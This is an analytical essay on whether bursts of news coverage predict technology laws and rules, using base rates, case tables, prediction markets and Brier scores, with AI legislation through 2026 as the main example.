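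Other members of Congress want to go further. Sanders has called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, proposes a joint committee of both chambers on AI safety, modeled on the one Congress created for atomic energy in 1946. Newsweek also cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91 percent of Americans said the country should establish safety guardrails for AI. People who want a ban on superintelligence and people who want companies to publish a safety plan could all have said yes, so the poll doesn't measure support for any particular policy.

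Public support may well not be enough to bring about regulation. Haven, director of the research institute Data & Society, argues that both parties have long given in to the technology industry. According to Newsweek, the outgoing Republican representative Thomas Massie predicts that Congress will never "bite the hand that feeds it". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects an intense few months for AI legislation and plans to campaign for strong rules. None of the three has named both a bill and a date, so their predictions are hard to score.

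### The chip rule

The clearest binding federal action on AI in the autumn of 2026, a Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19, had a different purpose. It requires licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as an interim final rule, which an agency can put into force before considering public comments.

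The rule took effect 66 days after AI warnings led the evening news, soon enough to fulfill a forecast of "binding federal action on AI" within three months. But the rule is meant to keep computing power from Chinese companies, while the September warnings were about AI that nobody could control. It also continues a policy that began on October 7, 2022, 54 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when the Commerce Department imposed its first broad controls on AI chip exports to China.

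Any method that relies on a burst of AI coverage would have missed those first controls. Security agencies had the legal power to impose them, had long worried about China and needed little public support. Both rules fit what Schiff found in the federal strategy documents, where economic and geopolitical concerns mattered more than social harm. In September, Johnson used the same concern about China to argue against slowing AI development at home. A forecaster therefore needs to ask whether a proposed rule would restrict a foreign rival or an American company.

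### How far each burst got

The table gives each burst twelve months to produce federal action on its main subject, except where that period has not ended.

| Burst | Federal result | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and the open letters, from November 2022 | Hearing; executive order with a binding reporting requirement | Stricter requirements in the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024 |
| Altman's dismissal, November 2023 | Agency inquiry; no new rule | No new rule |
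| Fake Biden calls, January 2024 | Binding FCC ruling after 18 days | State laws on deepfakes in elections |
| Fake images of Taylor Swift, January 2024 | Two bills through the Senate; statute only after almost 16 months | California laws on sexual deepfakes |
| Debate over SB 1047, August 2024 | No AI safety statute | Veto in California; SB 53 thirteen months later |
| New models, spring and summer 2026 | Introduced bill to ban superintelligence; no safety statute so far | New York's RAISE Act was already law |
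| Industry warnings, September 2026 | Statements and a House caucus; no safety statute so far | Local votes on data centers, a separate issue |

The FCC and the president acted within a year because they could use powers they already had. Congress has not passed a statute within a year of any of these bursts, although the one-year windows for the two from 2026 are still open. The window for the September warnings closes on September 14, 2027, which gives the new Congress about eight months.

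## How long a policy window stays open

A policy window can be much shorter or longer than twelve months, even though that is a convenient deadline for a forecast. When campaigners warn that a window is closing, they may mean that reporters are moving on, that officials are losing interest, or that too little time remains to pass a particular bill. These events can happen years apart. The Federal Trade Commission penalized Facebook sixteen months after the Cambridge Analytica story, when the first rush of coverage was long over.

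### How long a burst lasts

Media storms on the front page of the *New York Times* lasted 16 days on average. A burst has to last at least a week to count as a storm, so this average leaves out shorter ones.

*When it Rains, it Pours* reports a similar figure for online news, based on 4.2 million articles that 815 outlets published between April 2020 and December 2021. The researchers used software to group articles about the same story. They called a story a storm if coverage lasted at least a week and at least five outlets each gave it 3 percent or more of their articles during some three-day period. They found 98 storms, which lasted 15 days on average. A few long storms, lasting up to 54 days, raised that average, and the median was 11 days. About half of the storms peaked within four or five days.

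Thirteen storms peaked on or after the fifteenth day. Eight of these were about events that people could anticipate, such as court cases, elections and bills going through Congress. Coverage of the trial of Derek Chauvin, the police officer who killed George Floyd, peaked 48 days after the story began, on the day of the verdict. An unusually long burst may therefore signal that an official decision is coming, but a forecaster could often have looked up the date of that decision.

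Bursts look shorter when researchers don't require them to last a week. *News waves in a changing media landscape 1950-2014* (van Atteveldt, Ruigrok and colleagues, 2018) searched almost four million articles from the Dutch newspaper *De Telegraaf* for periods of exceptional attention to a topic. It included short surges if coverage was extremely heavy on at least one day. These news waves lasted about eight days on average. The busiest day accounted for 20 to 35 percent of a wave's articles, and a week later there was almost no coverage.

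The Dutch news waves became only slightly shorter over time, although people often say that the news moves faster than it used to. They averaged 8.3 days from 1950 to 1970, 8.1 days from 1971 to 1994, and 7.6 days from 1999 to 2014. The data come from a single newspaper, and the software counted Christmas as a news wave and may have split some long stories into several waves. Still, a dramatic change in length would probably have been visible.

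Attention on social media has sped up more. In *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention* (2019), Lorenz-Spreen, Mønsted and colleagues found that hashtags in Twitter's top 50 stayed there for an average of 17.5 hours in 2013 but 11.9 hours in 2016. Interest also rose and fell more steeply over the years in Google searches, Reddit comments and cinema ticket sales. In their mathematical model, people copy what is already popular, so a topic grows until they have seen so much of it that they get bored and turn to something newer. If people produce and read posts faster, they get bored sooner, but the topic's peak is no higher.

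Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues found no such change in visits to Wikipedia pages or citations of scientific papers, and they did not measure news coverage. Their study is therefore weak evidence that policy windows are getting shorter, especially since legislators can keep working on a bill long after people stop using its hashtag.

### How long officials stay interested

Peters and Hogwood tested Downs's issue-attention cycle by comparing changes to federal organizations with 79 Gallup polls that asked about the country's most important problem. They could match twelve policy areas to the polls. In seven, government activity peaked in the same decade as public concern. In four, including education and the environment, it peaked in the following decade. Welfare was the only area where government activity peaked first.

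This suggests that officials can keep working on an issue for years after public interest peaks, although polls measure public concern rather than media coverage.

The kind of activity also changed after the first rush. In commerce, 38 percent of organizational changes in the 1930s replaced one body with another, compared with 76 percent in the 1940s. One explanation Peters and Hogwood offer is that governments that do a lot quickly make mistakes they later have to correct. An old burst of attention can therefore lead to new rules without fresh coverage, although a forecaster would find it hard to predict when.

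Coverage of genetically modified crops rose and fell twice while federal regulation hardly changed. *Attention Cycles and Frames in the Plant Biotechnology Debate* (Nisbet and Huge, 2006) analyzed 767 articles published in the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* between 1978 and 2004 and compared them with the history of regulation.

In 1986, the Reagan administration divided responsibility for biotechnology among three existing agencies without creating any new regulation, partly because it feared Congress would pass a special law. Coverage first peaked the next year, at only 31 articles, then fell to fewer than 20 a year for most of the 1990s. Regulators made some of their most important decisions during this quiet period. In 1992, the Food and Drug Administration issued rules that did not require companies to get its approval before selling genetically modified food.

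The second and larger peak came in 2000. Larry Bohlen, an environmentalist, suspected that StarLink, a modified corn approved only for animal feed, was getting into human food. He had some taco shells tested, then searched a newspaper database for a reporter who might be interested. The *Washington Post* published the story on September 18. Food companies recalled millions of boxes of taco shells and similar products, and the corn's developer faced an estimated $100 million in losses, but regulation changed only slightly.

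Nisbet and Huge think the timing hurt Bohlen's campaign, because a very close presidential election and then the disputed count in Florida dominated the news. Newspapers also left the subject mostly to business and science reporters, who wrote about markets and technical rules rather than a political scandal. The two newspapers together put only eight articles about plant biotechnology on their front pages that year. This is good evidence that even record coverage for a subject can be too little to move officials. It is weaker evidence of what would have happened after a true media storm.

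### From the first stories to a binding action

The table lists lead times from the main technology cases, shortest first.

| Start of the burst | Binding action | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Second 737 Max crash, March 2019 | US grounding order | 3 days |
| Fake Biden calls, January 2024 | FCC ruling on AI voices | 18 days |
| FTX's bankruptcy, November 2022 | Fraud charges | 32 days |
| Social media chiefs' hearing, January 2024 | REPORT Act | 97 days |
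| Cambridge Analytica, March 2018 | California's privacy act | 103 days |
| Australian newspaper campaign, May 2024 | Social media age limit | About 6 months |
| Oliver's second program, May 2017 | Repeal of net neutrality rules | 7 months |
| Oliver's first program, June 2014 | Net neutrality rules | 9 months |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Biden's executive order | 11 months |
| TikTok hearing, March 2023 | TikTok law | 13 months |
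| Cambridge Analytica, March 2018 | FTC settlement with Facebook | 16 months |
| Fake Taylor Swift images, January 2024 | TAKE IT DOWN Act | Almost 16 months |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | EU's AI Act enters into force | 20 months |
| Snowden's leaks, June 2013 | USA Freedom Act | 24 months |
| FTX's bankruptcy, November 2022 | GENIUS Act | 32 months |
| Libra announcement, June 2019 | EU's crypto law | Almost 4 years |

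The median is about ten months, but the cases vary too widely for it to predict any single case well. The seven orders, agency rules and enforcement cases had a median of seven months, compared with 16 months for the nine statutes. Only the grounding of the 737 Max happened within 16 days, the average length of a media storm in the *New York Times*.

A lead time also depends on which burst the researcher counts from. The GENIUS Act regulates stablecoins, so Libra may be a better starting point than FTX. Counted from Libra, the Act's lead time is more than six years.

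A more serious problem is that the table contains only cases that ended in binding action, which makes the process look faster than it is. The five federal statutes in the table had a median lead time of 16 months. But Congress has still not passed a general privacy law more than eight years after Cambridge Analytica, the Kids Online Safety Act five years after Frances Haugen's leaks, a law on crypto exchanges four years after FTX collapsed, or an AI safety law four years after ChatGPT's release. Each of these four has already taken more than 32 months, so adding them raises the median to 32 months however soon Congress passes them, and including forgotten bills would raise it further.

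### Snowden and the expiring law

The House nearly acted quickly after Snowden's leaks. On July 24, 2013, about seven weeks after the first stories, it voted 217 to 205 against an amendment to stop the bulk collection of phone records. The amendment would have passed the House if seven members had switched sides, although the Senate would still have had to agree.

In October, members of both chambers introduced the USA Freedom Act, which would have ended the bulk collection. Senate Republicans filibustered the bill the following year, and it expired with that Congress, according to C&RL News' *Washington Hotline*, a column for librarians. By then, a forecast that a surveillance law would pass within a year would have been a false alarm.

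The sponsors introduced a compromise version in April 2015. This time a deadline helped them, because Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which the government used to justify the program, was due to expire on June 1. On May 7, a federal appeals court ruled that Section 215 had never authorized the bulk collection. The House passed the bill six days later, 338 to 88. On May 31, the Senate majority leader, Mitch McConnell, failed to get a short extension of the old law, as the Congressional Record shows. Section 215 lapsed that night. The Senate passed the bill on June 2 by 67 votes to 32, and President Obama signed it the same day. The ban on bulk collection took effect 180 days later.

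The deadline forced Congress to decide but did not determine what it would decide. Senator Pat Toomey, who wanted to renew Section 215 largely unchanged, reminded his colleagues that Congress had renewed the Patriot Act in 2005, 2006, 2009, 2010 and 2011 (Congressional Record (2015)). Anyone forecasting from the expiry date alone would reasonably have expected another renewal.

By 2015, though, the public knew about the program. On its page about the *USA Freedom Act*, the House Judiciary Committee warned senators that no coalition existed for renewing Section 215 unchanged. The committee was promoting its own bill, but McConnell's failure suggests that it was right. Snowden's leaks probably changed what Congress was willing to pass, while the expiry date determined when it acted, so a forecaster needed to know about both.

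### What keeps a window open after the news moves on

An expiring law puts pressure on legislators because it changes what happens if they do nothing. Normally, the existing rules continue, which suits anyone who opposes a change. In June 2015, doing nothing meant losing Section 215 altogether, so even senators who liked the program had a reason to accept a compromise. California's legislators faced similar pressure in 2018, because the privacy measure would have gone to voters if the legislature had not passed a bill in time.

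A finished text also helps, because legislators can use it whenever an opportunity comes, but somebody has to keep it available. When the USA Freedom Act passed, Patrick Leahy, who had promoted it in the Senate with its sponsor, Mike Lee, thanked staff who had worked on it for nearly two years. Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar reintroduced the TAKE IT DOWN Act after the House let it expire. But a committed sponsor can't make up for a lack of votes. Representative Dennis Kucinich proposed bills on labeling and testing genetically modified food every year until 2005, and all of them failed.

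A new agency can keep a subject on the government's agenda for longer than any sponsor can. Peters and Hogwood point out that once an agency exists, its supporters no longer have to argue that the government should deal with the problem. The agency also has staff and money to promote new policies, or to resist them, particularly if they threaten its employees' jobs or the benefits of the people it serves. A new agency therefore makes further action more likely, but that action may not be stricter.

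### What closes it

Rival news can close a window quickly, as Bohlen found during the Florida recount. Eisensee and Strömberg's work on disaster relief is much stronger evidence because it covers thousands of cases. But relief needed only a quick decision, whereas a bill with a deadline and a sponsor can survive several weeks of other news.

A window can also close because people think the government has dealt with the problem. The biotechnology framework of 1986 seems to have had this effect, since it left decisions to agencies that few reporters followed. Coverage rose slightly the next year before it fell, so the framework didn't end public interest immediately. The case suggests that a modest first step doesn't necessarily lead to stricter rules, since officials may take it precisely to avoid them.

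Elections close windows by taking up legislators' time and giving them reasons to wait. On September 10, 2026, LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* cited a report that Klobuchar, Cruz and the Senate majority leader, John Thune, were negotiating an AI safety bill. The resignation of a worried Anthropic researcher largely motivated them. A few days later, some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). The issue had a burst of coverage and sponsors from both parties, but Congress had only a few working days left before the campaign.

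### A forecast from the calendar

Some forecasters start with the political calendar instead of the news. Early in 2026, *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* (Leicht, 2026) predicted deadlock on federal AI policy until the midterm elections. Leicht reasoned that Democrats could probably get any law then on offer from the next Congress too, on better terms and with more of the credit.

Leicht thought a window might open soon after the new Congress takes office in January 2027, because fewer members would be content to do nothing about AI. He expected it to close when the presidential primaries get going, from about late 2027, because candidates who want to campaign on AI would have a reason to block any compromise that settles the issue. With narrow majorities, a few of these candidates could stop a bill.

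Leicht's first prediction was correct, since Congress passed no AI safety law before the midterms. But this was an easy forecast, because Congress hadn't passed one in the previous three years either. His second prediction is more useful because it gives an approximate start and end, although he didn't assign it a probability.

A window of about ten or eleven months would be short for Congress. Of the five federal statutes in the table, only the REPORT Act passed that quickly, and the Senate had approved it before the burst. An AI safety law would probably have to build on an existing text, such as the FRONTIER Act or whatever comes out of the Senate negotiations. Thune will also lose control of the Senate's schedule in January, when Democrats take the majority.

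The president's veto is a further uncertainty. Leicht expected Trump to sign a bill that both parties supported, because vetoing it would be awkward for Vice President JD Vance, a likely presidential candidate. After the election, Londono (2026) placed more weight on the threat of a veto. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, he argued that the threat gives Congress a reason to choose light regulation. Both could be right if Congress passes a mild law, which looks much more likely than a strict one.

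Leicht expected public concern about AI to keep growing and thought this was why members of Congress would want to act, but he used the calendar to work out when they could. His method is hard to compare with a one-year forecast based on the September 2026 burst because the two periods overlap. An AI safety law in April 2027 would count as a success for both. A large burst of AI news in the spring of 2028 would be a better test, because someone who relies on bursts would then raise their estimate of the chance of a law that year, while Leicht's calendar implies that Congress would leave the subject to the presidential candidates.

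## How often a burst is followed by a rule, and what it adds to a forecast

Leicht's calendar indicates when an AI law is most likely, but not how likely it is. To estimate that probability, a forecaster has to start from a base rate, and the record of AI legislation contains several, from zero to more than 90 percent.

### Base rates for AI laws

Most bills in Congress fail. LegiScan's *US Congress Legislature* lists 19,315 bills introduced in the 118th Congress (2023 and 2024), of which 275, or 1.4 percent, completed the process. By the middle of 2026, 101 of the 16,767 bills introduced in the 119th Congress, or 0.6 percent, had done so.

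That share will probably rise, because Congress passes many of its laws at the end of its two-year term. According to the Washington Examiner's *Current Congress on track to end as least productive*, only 137 bills had become law with about two weeks of the 118th Congress left, half of the final total. Legis1 found that Congresses since 2003 have nearly doubled their number of laws after the first 534 days. The current Congress had passed 101 laws by that point.

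Counts of AI bills vary by source. Virginia Commonwealth University's Wilder School cites a Brennan Center count of more than 150 in Congress in 2023 and 2024, none of which passed. A narrower tally in the Federal Bar Association's *Developing or Using Artificial Intelligence* found 22 bills on the use of AI by mid-June 2025, one of which had become law. Bullis (2026) reported dozens of AI bills across the two chambers by September 2026 in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*.

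State legislatures pass far more AI laws. The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from *2025 State of State AI Policy* by MultiState, a firm that tracks state bills. For 2023, the number of bills comes from MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation Tracker 2026* (2026), and the number of laws comes from Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance*. The count of laws for 2026 comes from Brennen's *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026).

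| Bills | Introduced | Became law | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress, all subjects, 2023–24 | 19,315 | 275 | 1.4% |
| Congress, all subjects, 2025 to mid-2026 | 16,767 | 101 | 0.6% so far |
| Congress, AI, 2023–24 | Over 150 | 0 | 0% |
| Congress, use of AI, January to mid-June 2025 | 22 | 1 | 5% so far |
| States, AI, 2023 | Under 200 | 49 | Different counters |
| States, AI, 2024 | 634 | 99 | 16% |
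| States, AI, 2025 | 1,208 | 144 | 12% |
| States, AI, 2026 | 1,561 by March | 109 by July 1 | Different counters |

The state totals vary with the definition of an AI law. For 2025, MultiState counted 144, Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026) counted 150 and Brennen counted 159. The pace has slowed a little in 2026 compared with 2025, when Brennen had counted 121 laws by July 1.

### One bill, or any bill?

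These shares estimate the chance that a particular bill will pass. Forecasters more often want to know the chance that any law on a subject will pass within a year, which can be much higher or lower.

In 2025, about 12 percent of state AI bills became law. But by Brennen's count, 46 of the 50 states enacted at least one AI law that year, so a typical state had a 92 percent chance of enacting one. Only two states (4 percent), California and New York, enacted a law that year requiring developers of the most powerful models to manage and report serious risks.

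The 92 percent includes many laws that require nothing of AI companies. MultiState found that just 28 of its 144 laws placed specific requirements on private developers or users of AI systems. Another 67 dealt with deepfakes, and 27, such as those that set up a study group, contained no mandates.

The arithmetic for Congress is more misleading. If each of 150 AI bills had a 1.4 percent chance of passing, independent of the others, the chance of at least one law would be 1 − 0.986^150, or about 88 percent, but none passed. Bills on the same subject often fail together because they need support from the same committee chairs and raise the same disputes, and some are rival versions of one idea.

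Counts of failed bills can also include bills that became law as part of larger ones. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that Congress enacted fewer than 30 AI bills from 2017 to May 2025, nearly half of them as provisions in spending or defense acts. The University of Virginia's *Is Congress Getting Anything Done?* describes a study which found that hundreds of bills from the 118th Congress became law inside larger packages. The number of bills introduced isn't much more meaningful. On one day in March 2023, Representative Andy Biggs introduced 521 funding bills, none of which went any further.

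It is better to count years than bills. According to the Congressional Research Service, none of the AI laws since 2017 created broad powers to regulate AI. Congress did not pass such a law in the rest of 2025 either, so the record is zero in nine years. To estimate a probability from a record with no successes, one common statistical correction adds half a success and half a failure, which gives 0.5 in 10, or 5 percent. Another adds one of each, which gives 1 in 11, or 9 percent. A yearly base rate of 5 percent is reasonable for a broad federal AI law, though nine years is a short record and Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027.

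### What one burst does to a forecast

The likelihood ratio determines how far a burst should move that 5 percent. It is how many times more common bursts are before a law than in comparable periods without one. Nobody has measured this ratio properly for technology laws, so the numbers here are illustrative. If bursts come before 60 percent of laws but also occur in 20 percent of periods that end with no law, the ratio is 60 divided by 20, or 3.

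Imagine 1,000 periods of one year each. With a 5 percent base rate, 50 of them end in a law.

| | Law | No law | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burst | 30 | 190 | 220 |
| No burst | 20 | 760 | 780 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Of the 220 periods with a burst, shown in the first row, 30 end in a law. Seeing a burst raises a forecaster's estimate of the chance of a law from 5 percent to about 14 percent, and seeing none lowers it to about 2.6 percent. Most bursts are still not followed by a law. Someone who predicted a law after every burst would make 30 correct forecasts and raise 190 false alarms, and would miss 20 of the 50 laws.

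Odds make the calculation quicker. A 5 percent chance is odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 3 gives odds of 3 to 19, which is again about 14 percent.

If the forecast is instead for a congressional hearing, with a base rate of 60 percent and the same likelihood ratio, the burst raises the odds from 3:2 to 9:2, or a chance of about 82 percent. The burst is equally strong evidence for a law, but a law remains unlikely because its base rate is lower.

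For a forecaster who already knows the date of an agency's vote, the ratio may be close to 1.

### When bursts hardly ever stop

Bursts of media coverage are useful evidence only if they are fairly rare when no rule is coming. AI had heavy bursts in the spring, summer and autumn of 2026, so a forecaster who looked back over almost any few months that year would have found one.

Suppose that bursts occur in 95 percent of the years before an AI law and in 85 percent of other years. The likelihood ratio drops to about 1.1. A burst then raises the chance of a law from 5 percent to 5.6 percent, and the chance of a hearing from 60 percent to about 63 percent. A year without a burst would be more informative, lowering the chance of a law to 1.7 percent, but such years would be uncommon.

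Counting only the largest surges above AI's recent trend would make bursts rare again and might restore some of their value for forecasting. The same approach would help with other subjects, because coverage of regulation in general has also grown. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *The Trend and Fluctuations in News Attention to Regulation* (2022) tracked articles about regulation of any kind as a share of everything published in seven American newspapers. From 2016 to 2022, that share was 31 percent higher than before the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008.

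### Fifteen well-known bursts

At least fifteen well-known bursts of American technology news since 2012 are old enough to check whether a federal rule followed within a year. The next table counts any statute, regulation or binding order on the burst's main subject in that year, whether it tightened or loosened the rules. It leaves out enforcement cases, because agencies bring so many that almost any technology would have one in an average year. It also leaves out Snowden's leaks, which led to limits on a government program rather than on a company's product.

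| | Binding federal rule within a year | No such rule |
|---|---|---|
| Burst | 6: net neutrality in 2014 and 2017, the second 737 Max crash, ChatGPT, the fake Biden calls, the social media chiefs' hearing in 2024 | 9: SOPA and PIPA, Cambridge Analytica, Libra, Haugen's documents, FTX, the 2023 TikTok hearing, Altman's dismissal, the fake Taylor Swift images, SB 1047 |
| No burst | At least 2: the chip export controls of 2022, the FCC's restoration of net neutrality in 2024 | Nobody has counted |

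A rule followed six of the fifteen bursts, or 40 percent. That is much higher than the 14 percent in the worked example, but five of the six rules were decisions by an agency or the president. Only one burst was followed by a statute within a year, the REPORT Act, and the Senate had already passed that bill before the burst. The TikTok law and the TAKE IT DOWN Act missed the one-year window by one and four months, respectively. One of the agency decisions repealed net neutrality, so a forecast of stricter rules would have been right for five of the fifteen bursts.

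The 40 percent is also probably too high for an ordinary burst. People remember these cases because they led to a rule or to a spectacular failure such as SOPA's. Gadgets that dominated the technology pages for ten days and then disappeared, with no hearing or bill, get left out. Adding thirty such bursts would cut the success rate to 13 percent.

The table also undercounts rules that followed no burst. Stanford HAI counted 58 AI-related federal regulations in 2025 alone, including presidential orders, and few of them can have followed a burst about their own subject. The number of rules without a burst must be far higher than two, which would mean that bursts precede a smaller share of rules than the table suggests.

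The empty cell is an even bigger problem, because we can't calculate the likelihood ratio without it. The ratio would be about 4 if there were 40 comparable periods with neither a burst nor a rule, but about 1.6 if there were only ten. More detail about the fifteen famous cases wouldn't show which count is closer to the truth.

### A model with a score of 0.96

*Framing Matters* (Sheshadri, Hang and Singh, 2018) makes a much stronger claim, reporting an F-measure of 0.96 for predicting legislation from news patterns. The F-measure combines the share of a model's positive predictions that were right with the share of real cases it found, and a perfect score is 1.

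The researchers collected articles from the *New York Times* and the *Guardian* on surveillance, cyberbullying, drones, children's privacy and HTML5, a standard for building web pages. For each year, they measured the number of articles, their average tone and how similar they were to one another. A major event usually raises both the number of articles and their similarity, since everybody is writing about the same thing. The model used the changes in these measures since the previous year to label each year as likely or unlikely to have significant legislative activity.

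Each year has only one label, so there is very little data. The model was right in 13 of 14 years on surveillance and in five of seven on HTML5. It scored 0.875 on drones, with eight labels, and had a perfect score on children's privacy. Surveillance had no activity in most years, so a model that always predicted none would have been right in about ten of the 14.

The overall score of 0.96 is hard to reproduce. With two errors in seven years, the F-measure for HTML5 can't be higher than 0.83. Even with a perfect score on cyberbullying, the simple average of the five topics would be only about 0.93. An average that gave more weight to the longer series could come closer.

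"Legislative activity" is also a lenient test of a forecast, because it includes laws that legislators debated or amended, as well as those they enacted. In the HTML5 case, Sheshadri and colleagues cite the Personal Data Protection and Breach Accountability Act, a Senate bill that never passed, as the response to a leak of Facebook users' data. By this standard, KOSA would count as several successes even without being enacted.

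Timing matters most for a forecaster, and the model used a whole year's news to label that same year. Coverage of drones peaked in 2015, the year to which Sheshadri and colleagues date the first American drone legislation, but a forecaster would not have had all of that year's news until it was over. Some of that news may well have been about the legislation itself. The GW Regulatory Studies Center found spikes in coverage of regulation in July 2002 and July 2010, when Congress passed major laws on corporate accounting and on banks. A model that is allowed to use July's news to "predict" a law passed in July will look extremely accurate, but it can't be used to forecast that law in June.

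Sheshadri and colleagues also picked subjects and periods in which they knew coverage had changed, rather than sampling at random. These are the kind of famous cases that distort the table of fifteen bursts.

A broader companion paper, *The Causal Link between News Framing and Legislation* (Sheshadri, Hang and Singh, 2018), compares nearly 100,000 articles on about fifty subjects with federal laws from 1989 onwards. About 42 percent of the laws followed a period when articles were both numerous and similar to one another. A forecaster who waited for such a period would have missed the other 58 percent or so.

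Calculating a likelihood ratio requires both the 42 percent and the false alarm rate, which is the share of years without a law in which such periods occur. The paper doesn't give the false alarm rate, and the result depends heavily on it. Suppose again that the base rate is 5 percent. If such periods occur in 10 percent of the years without a law, seeing one raises the chance of a law to 18 percent. If they occur in 20 percent of those years, the chance rises to 10 percent, and if they occur in 42 percent, it stays at 5 percent.

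### Predicting bills without the news

In 2012, Tae Yano, Noah Smith and John Wilkerson used data other than news coverage to predict whether bills in Congress would survive committee, where most fail. Their starting model used facts about the sponsor and the committee, such as the sponsor's party. Adding the text of the bills significantly reduced the model's errors.

John Nay took this further in 2017 with nearly 70,000 bills introduced from 2001 to 2015, of which 2,513 became law. He trained his models on past Congresses and tested them on the next one, so the predictions used no information from the future. At introduction, a bill's context, including whether its sponsor belonged to the majority party, predicted enactment better than its text did, but the text was the better predictor when he used the latest information. This is probably because legislators revise the bills they intend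 to pass, so a rewritten text is a sign of progress. Using text and context together worked best at both times.

Nay's test is a much better example for research on bursts to follow than *Framing Matters*, because it was larger and used only past data to forecast later outcomes. It also provides a baseline that is harder to beat than a plain base rate. If a burst makes a senator in the majority rewrite her bill, the new text may already contain any information a forecaster could have gained from the burst. To find out, researchers would have to add media coverage to a model like Nay's and see whether its forecasts improved.

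Models that estimate the chance that a particular bill will pass under its own number can miss an AI rule that reaches the president as a few pages of the defense bill.

### What traders paid for AI laws

Prediction markets offer a different kind of forecast. Traders buy contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens, so a price of 17 cents corresponds roughly to a 17 percent chance. They can combine information from the news, the calendar and the text of the bills.

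Kalshi, an American exchange, ran a market on whether a law regulating AI would pass by the end of 2025. Kalshi's *AI regulation becomes federal law this year?* gave examples such as a ban on AI systems or limits on how companies could train or use them. Quiver Quantitative reported the market at 6 percent late in the year, apparently in November. In May, Trump had signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which covers AI-generated images. If traders had expected the exchange to count that law, the price would have been close to 100 percent.

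*Expert Predictions on What's at Stake in AI Policy in 2026* (Branch and Beller, 2026) describes the TAKE IT DOWN Act as the only action Congress took on AI in 2025. So the answer to Kalshi's question, as traders apparently read it, was no.

Two markets asked similar questions about 2026:

- ClearMarket's *Will AI regulation become law by the end of 2026?* shows a Kalshi market at 17 percent around June 3. Traders had put about $7,100 into it in total, and $31 in the previous day.
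- Miller (2026), in *Understanding the Low Odds of a Federal AI Safety Bill by 2027*, reported a price of 13 percent on Polymarket, a larger exchange, on May 30. Its traders had exchanged around $99,000 since the market opened in November 2025.

Both prices are somewhat higher than the 5 to 9 percent base rate, which may be partly because the markets would count narrower laws. According to Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?*, a law would count under Kalshi's rules even if it only barred products built on large language models from certain uses, such as talking to customers.

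The few known prices give little sign of jumps during bursts. Polymarket's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* shows the same contract at 28 percent when total trading was slightly lower, at $98,173. Since that total can only grow, the 28 percent price probably came first. If so, the price had fallen by half by the end of May, although Anthropic had announced Mythos in April. It could have jumped for a few days in between. Solflare lists Kalshi's market at 32 percent but on an unknown date, so that price can't be connected with a burst.

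A fair comparison needs the exchanges' full price histories, particularly for the weeks of June 4 and September 14, 2026. In the June week, Obernolte and Trahan released a draft AI bill that would block some state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. In the September week, warnings about AI led the evening news. If the price moved more in June than in September, traders considered a bipartisan draft better evidence than a burst of media attention. Even then, small markets are poor evidence, because one trader can move the price when only $31 changes hands in a day.

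The time left before the deadline also affects these prices. On October 10, Polymarket's traders gave the CLARITY Act, a crypto bill, a 5 percent chance of passing, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts the U.S. Clarity Act's odds of passage at just 5%* (2026). The bill had passed the House and a Senate committee, which no broad AI bill had done by May. But it had just failed a Senate vote, and Congress had little time left.

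Both AI markets for 2026 are open until the end of December, and no law that clearly qualifies has passed. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, as Lau and colleagues reported. On September 29, leading AI executives signed an accord with President Trump on the safety of their most advanced models. The accord is voluntary, so it doesn't count in either market.

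### How to test the claim fairly

Expert predictions are rarely precise enough to test. In Branch and Beller's collection, Asad Ramzanali of Vanderbilt University predicted in January 2026 that some technology bills would clear a committee or perhaps a chamber, and that Congress would enact a bill that "feels responsive to a crisis". The first prediction was right, since the House passed the KIDS Act. The second is hard to test because almost any law could fit that description. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union thought states would keep passing AI laws "but perhaps at a lighter pace". Brennen's count of 109 laws by July, down from 121, supports him so far, but Venzke gave no number or probability.

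A proper test would begin with a list of technologies, chosen before anyone looks at the coverage. Fifty might be enough if the list included dull ones, like elevators and hearing aids, as well as AI. The test would then need a definition of a burst that software can apply without human judgment. A week could qualify, for example, if five named newspapers printed at least 30 articles on the technology and at least two and a half times their weekly average for the previous three months.

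The forecasters would then write down that they expect a statute, or a final rule in the *Federal Register* (the government's official journal), within twelve months. They would forecast separately whether it will tighten or loosen regulation. A voluntary accord like the one in September would not count, however much coverage it got.

The twelve months should start on the day the burst qualifies, because nobody can use a signal before it exists. This would exclude the grounding of the 737 Max, because the order came three days after the crash, before a weekly count could have shown a burst.

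For each subject, the forecasters would record three probabilities at regular intervals, including in quiet periods. One would use the base rate alone, one the base rate and the official calendar, and one the base rate, the calendar and any burst. If the third set of forecasts is no better than the second, bursts add nothing for people who follow the calendar, as the skeptics claim.

The usual way to compare such forecasts is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), averaged over all the forecasts. Lower scores are better. If no qualifying AI law passes in 2026, Kalshi's 17 percent will score about 0.029 and a base-rate forecast of 5 percent will score 0.0025. The base rate would score much better, but a result on one question is very little evidence, since a forecast of zero would score even better.

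The 1,000 illustrative periods give an idea of how much a burst could improve the score.

| Forecast | Brier score, base rate alone | Brier score, with bursts | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law, base rate 5% | 0.0475 | 0.0454 | 4% |
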